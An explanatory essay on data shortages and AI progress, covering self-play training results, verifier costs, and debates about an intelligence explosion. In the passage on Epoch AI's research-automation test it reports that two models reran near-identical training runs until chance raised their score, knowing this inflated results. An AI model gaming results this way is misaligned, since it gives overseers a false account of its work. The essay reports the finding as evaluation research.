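R-Zero is closed-loop training, because the solver judges its own answers. It works as long as the solver's most common answer is usually right. In tests by Li, He and colleagues, R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. Absolute Zero, which has an outside check, reached only 46.4, perhaps because it practised on code rather than mathematics.

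The label "zero data", often given to methods like these, refers only to the later stage of training. The models had already been pre-trained on a great deal of human text.

### How far closed-loop training goes

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared closed-loop training with training on true answers. They used puzzles in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is who from what they say. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each of two versions of Google's Gemma 3 solved after one stage of training.

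| Training | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| The model judges its answers | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| The model also revises its answers | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 46.6 | 53.6 |

A second stage on harder puzzles took the smaller model to 44.8% with its own judgement and 53.3% with true answers, so the advantage of true answers grew as training went on. The larger model's near-tie at 52.8% against 53.6% is less impressive because it compares only one stage. It still suggests that stronger models judge their own work better, at least on puzzles with a definite solution. When Qi and colleagues trained the smaller model on a broad set of reasoning questions, many of which had no automatic check, its score on a standard mathematics test rose by only 1.6 points.

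Longer runs can make a model worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy peaked in round 4, levelled off and began to decline in round 9. To see why, they trained a small model on each round's questions and answers and tested how well it predicted the next round's. By round 3, it predicted the next round's material as well as the material it had trained on, so the loop had already stopped producing anything new. They propose giving more weight to unfamiliar examples and stopping when the examples are no longer new. Stopping early prevents the decline, but it doesn't remove the limit on how far the loop can improve the model.

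Some of the trouble comes from invalid questions. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to check a sample of 200 questions from each round of R-Zero. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. R-Zero's filter made this worse, lowering the round-five share to 28%. A question with a missing condition probably gets several different answers, and R-Zero treats that disagreement as a sign of the right difficulty. Repairing the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273 raised the trained model's average score from 46.5 to 49.9.

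The questions also became repetitive. Three types made up 60% of a sample from round five, although the wording varied enough to escape the penalty for repetition. Li, He and colleagues had found the same problem earlier in the year. Their remedy keeps a record of past questions and compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. In their own tests, the model was still improving after five rounds and finished 3.5 points above R-Zero's score. Li, Huang and colleagues reran both methods and found that their best scores differed by only 0.7 points, but they were promoting a rival method.

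That rival method first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions, then rewards the challenger only for valid, new ones. After ten rounds, the model was 5.8 points above its starting score, while R-Zero's was 11.6 points below. This is the longest sustained gain among these studies. But the solver learned to recognise invalid questions from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, so the training still relied partly on an outside model.

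Other remedies use human data. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) sorted about 12,500 existing mathematics problems into 128 groups and rewarded the challenger for writing questions in neglected groups. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave the challenger a few human-made examples at a time and mixed some into the solver's training. The examples came from a random 1% or 5% of a 232,000-question collection.

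An 8-billion-parameter model trained with 5% of the collection averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole collection. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.7, well below the 54.3 it reached with the whole collection. So self-play replaced about 95% of the human questions for the larger model at this stage of training. Most improvements on R-Zero rely on some outside source of information, but that source can be small.

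### New skill or sharpened skill

These results leave open whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do anything it could not already do. On one view, it only makes the model more likely to give correct answers that it already gave sometimes. If so, what the model learned from human text in pre-training would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Training that brings the 5% up to 50% therefore raises the single-attempt success rate much more than it raises pass@32. If training adds new skill, pass@k should rise clearly even for large k, because the model can now solve problems it never solved before.

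Qi and colleagues found that closed-loop training raised pass@1 but left pass@32 almost unchanged. Song, Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k fell over successive rounds when k was large, perhaps because the model could not recognise rare correct answers and so was trained to stop giving them. Both results support the sharpening view, but the model graded its own answers in both studies, so they are weaker evidence about training with an outside verifier.

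AlphaProof is evidence on the other side. After full training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with a small search of 300 simulations, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. AlphaGo Zero is even clearer evidence, because it learned without human games and so had no human skill to sharpen.

The two views are closer than they look. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10 billion attempts, which is effectively never. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 90% a step, the model will complete the proof about 35% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, yet the model can now do something that no realistic number of attempts would have achieved before. This needs a verifier that stays reliable as the problems get harder, which a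 model judging its own answers does not seem to be. In the two-stage comparison by Qi and colleagues, the smaller model solved 21% of the largest puzzles after closed-loop training and 28% after training on true answers.

### The cost of checks

Outside games, mathematics and code, somebody usually has to build the verifier. AI companies buy training environments, which are simulated tasks with a built-in way of scoring the result. Trajectory Labs builds them for several leading AI companies, and its chief executive, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that a lack of human experts severely limits production. The company makes environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing the tasks requires people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warned that working too fast would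 "just produce slop". He has an interest in describing his product as hard to make, but he also knows the work first-hand.

Transformer reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on computing. They could therefore afford to spend much more on data, but money cannot quickly increase the number of people with a rare skill. The shortage is in quality and coverage, so more ordinary text would not relieve it.

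For some tasks, nobody knows how to build a good verifier. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed research on self-play and found it concentrated in fields where answers are easy to check. In other fields, the obvious substitute is another model acting as judge. The team tested nine such judges on 150 pairs of answers chosen to expose bias toward length, formatting or a confident tone. The judges preferred the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving them written marking criteria raised this to between 64% and 84%. Good criteria can therefore replace part of a verifier, but someone has to write them for each kind of task.

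Scientific discovery is harder still. Yu, Mou and colleagues point out that feedback is rare and late, and that the right standard for judging a result may become clear only after many experiments. AlphaProof could learn from attempts at millions of problems because Lean checked them automatically. A model that had to wait for a long experiment to check each attempt would have far fewer attempts to learn from.

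## Arguments about what a data shortage would do to automated AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and slow experimental science. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs, but finding out whether a new method improves a large model may take weeks of training. How much a data shortage matters therefore depends on which part of the process it affects. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research institute Forethought distinguishes three stages: developers scale up their models until AI matches people at AI research, a software intelligence explosion follows inside a data centre, and AI then learns the rest of the economy's work. Several well-known arguments apply to only one of these stages.

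### Automating AI research

Davidson thinks data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data showing research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. If skills learned through reinforcement learning carry over poorly to other tasks, developers may have to build training data for most of the work in AI research. That would take a long time, because the work includes more than sixty tasks by Epoch AI's count.

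Agents already do a lot of AI research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, agents were still doing less than people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But people directed the work in this study, and they knew exactly what they were trying to improve.

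In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether models can do a whole research project alone. The models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

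Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. A more generous assessment puts Sol at 35%, but its method slowed training and seems to have been copied from earlier work. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, although their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results.

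A shortage of data could explain the failure, since researchers publish their successes more often than the failed attempts behind them. But newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also fell short of its score, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text, so carrying out the idea was an obstacle too. Epoch did not vary the training data, so the test can't show whether more examples of research would remove that obstacle. The test also covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

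### What changes once AI does the research

Davidson places the start of a software intelligence explosion at parity, the point at which a company would make as much research progress with its AI alone as with its human researchers alone. Because people and AI have different strengths, he estimates that together they would supply about ten times as much cognitive labour as people alone. If labour and computing each account for half of research progress, software progress would be about three times as fast (10^0.5).

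He does not expect having too little data to matter much at this stage. Software progress means reaching the same capability with less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. With a fixed stock of chips, training sets could not grow by orders of magnitude anyway, because processing more text takes more computing.

Data quality is more of a concern. Developers now improve their data by filtering out poor text, paying experts for demonstrations and building training tasks from existing software. All of these methods draw on skill that people already have. Once AI is better than the best people, it will have to create better examples itself, by thinking about each one for longer or by designing harder tasks. Davidson expects this to work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but he expects slower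 progress. He adds that in many fields, data have been approaching the level of top experts for some time. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

The other problem, which he calls a paradigm tax, is that a technique AI invents will have no large body of writing for models to learn from. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A few AI-written papers on a new technique would not be enough, because models need far more examples than people do to learn something new. AI could therefore fall behind people on the techniques it invented, even if it matched them on the ones it inherited. It could write its own examples, but that would take time and computing power.

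Epoch's test is weak evidence that models have more trouble with techniques that little has been written about. SDPO was a recent technique, and models that remembered details of the paper still could not match its results. But Epoch did not compare SDPO with a technique that people have written about for years, so the models may have failed for unrelated reasons.

A stronger objection, from a reader of Davidson's essay, is that good research taste has to keep up with a moving field, which means learning from the few results available so far. An explosion might therefore be impossible until AI learns as efficiently as people do. Davidson replies to a similar point in a footnote. At parity, he says, people would still do the parts of the work with little data, and AI working alone could get by with constant testing and a lot of thinking. This reply is reasonable for the start of an explosion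 but less convincing for later on, when a few human researchers would have to judge far more work than they could read.

Davidson concludes that data shortages would delay an intelligence explosion but not stop it, and he would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes.

### Would progress still accelerate?

Davidson's main argument is that losing human data makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence, he says a 50% handicap would lengthen those steps to six months and one and a half months. The second step would still be much faster than the first.

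This works only if the handicap stays the same. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if it grows.

| Handicap | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Grows by half at each step | 12 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Doubles at each step | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Progress keeps accelerating as long as the handicap grows more slowly than the steps would otherwise shrink. In this example the steps halve in length, so a handicap that doubled at each step would cancel the acceleration completely, and every further step would take a year. If the steps continued to halve indefinitely, they would take 24 months altogether. A constant 50% handicap would raise that total to 36 months, and one that grew by half at each step would raise it to 48.

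Davidson argues that the handicap would be constant because AI can lose the benefit of human data only once. A system far above human level has as much human data to learn from as one slightly above it. The paradigm tax should even disappear once AI can learn new ideas from a few examples.

The best evidence that a data shortage would increasingly handicap automated AI research comes from closed-loop training, where gains usually faded after a few rounds. AlphaProof, which had an exact verifier, kept improving, so the handicap probably grows when harder work is also harder to check. Experiments give AI research an outside check on whether a method works, but they can't quickly show whether a decision about what to study for the next year was right.

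Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* adds that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve. That could also indicate a growing handicap, although forecasts based on past progress already include some of this rising cost. Nobody has yet measured the handicap in AI research well above human level, where it matters most.

A small increase in the handicap would matter a lot if acceleration was only just possible without it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains that forecasters summarise the chances of an explosion in a number, r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r, and progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

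Davidson himself points out that some improvements work better in larger training runs, so software progress might be only half as fast if the computing used for training stopped growing. That would halve r, for example from 1.6 to 0.8, and he thinks it could very plausibly prevent an explosion. He counts this as a shortage of computing, since it would arise however much data there was.

### Better algorithms or better data

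Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate from past gains in efficiency, so the source of those gains matters. Ho's best guess is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models are fairly similar in design.

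*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that much of the improvement came from better data. Millidge considers the design and training of Qwen3 practically identical to those of the older Llama 2, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He credits its training data, which developers chose or generated to teach the skills that benchmarks test. He admits that he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. He proposes testing whether design or data makes more difference by training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same amount of computing.

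The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees that data matter most. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can train on a leading model's output, he argues, but they can't copy its hidden training tricks, so data must be driving progress. His argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because developers also learn about each other's methods from published papers.

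Another explanation is that a few design changes become more valuable as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from the Chinchilla law's better balance of model size and data. As computing rose thirtyfold, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold. But the experiments were small, and the estimate for large models extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

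They measure how well a model predicts text, whereas Millidge is concerned with useful skills, so both could be right. Fogelson, a coauthor, has also clarified that they do not claim data must explain the rest of the gain. Ho thinks both explanations matter, but that better data is the more likely cause of the past year's progress, because capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

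If data were the main cause of AI progress, Davidson thinks forecasts of an intelligence explosion may be too aggressive, since data will be harder to improve above human level. Ho, however, suggests that better data may not require larger training runs, so automated researchers might keep progress going just by building better training environments. An automated researcher could also test thousands of ways to filter web text, but the gains from filtering a fixed collection are limited. New environments don't have that limit, though outside mathematics and code they depend on scarce experts. On balance, Ho has come to think an explosion is less likely, mainly because of limits on computing.

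### Learning the rest of the economy's work

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) he denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to get better at its own tests without getting much better at real work.

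He argues that models become good at what they practise, and that the data needed to practise most jobs do not exist. People have written a great deal about running companies and negotiating, but very little of it records the steps someone took and what resulted. Learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Better sample efficiency would not help, he argues, because even a perfect learner needs some data to learn from.

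Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because an AI that does not understand a job cannot tell whether its simulation of the job is accurate. Automatic checks can mislead even in programming. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one benchmark. Some of the information also does not exist until people act. Nobody knows which product customers will prefer until the products are on sale, so no simulation can contain that preference before then.

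Reed makes an exception for code, because the text of a program is the work itself and AI companies use their own coding tools. AI research is similar because, as Davidson points out, an AI company can watch its systems do research and see exactly where they fail. Reed's argument is therefore much stronger against rapid progress in the wider economy than against a software intelligence explosion.

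In a related argument, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which is right for the largest training sets. Larger models would not close the gap, because under the Chinchilla scaling law even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss.

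In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel adds that a verifier is not enough if a model cannot repeat the task. A thousand agents can attempt the same programming problem at once, each with its own copy, but they cannot all run the same election campaign. Even one campaign may take months to produce a result.

Transformer reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the development of self-driving cars with that of AlphaZero. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero took hours and the cars have taken decades, because safety and other practical constraints slow each round of learning for the cars.

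Davidson replies that a better learning method could do more than these arguments suggest. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can train networks to play either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved in conditions very unlike a modern office, yet people can learn accountancy. An AI company could develop a method on some digital tasks, check it on very different ones, and then try it on a few real jobs. Reed doubts that a company could pick the best method without testing methods on a wide range of real problems.

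Recent results give Davidson some support. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that models struggled to learn from experience on EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game. Ou later reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that newer models improved almost as much as people do over ten games. But a board game has fixed rules and a clear result, which most jobs lack. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

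Davidson accepts that even an efficient learner would need some data from real jobs. He suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would capture about 300 years of experience per occupation. Companies might refuse to share what they know with a system that could also serve their competitors, but he expects many to agree if they get exclusive use of the model trained on their data. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

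Reed thinks the recordings would be much less useful than that. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, explained the work aloud and answered the AI's questions, he told Transformer, it would take months to collect enough data to begin. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. He expects the first attempt to fail and thinks developers would then need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Such delays could add several years.

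Three hundred years of experience recorded in four months would include many routine tasks but, unlike a long career, would not show how any decision turned out five years later. Davidson's estimate is therefore more plausible for jobs with quick results, such as bookkeeping, than for running a company or developing a drug.

Patel expects AI models to get much of the missing data from the jobs they do, and to share what they learn with every copy. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes him suggesting that this could produce an intelligence explosion even without further algorithmic progress. But this would depend on people letting AI do the work, and Narayanan argues that adoption happens at human speed and so limits how fast AI can improve.
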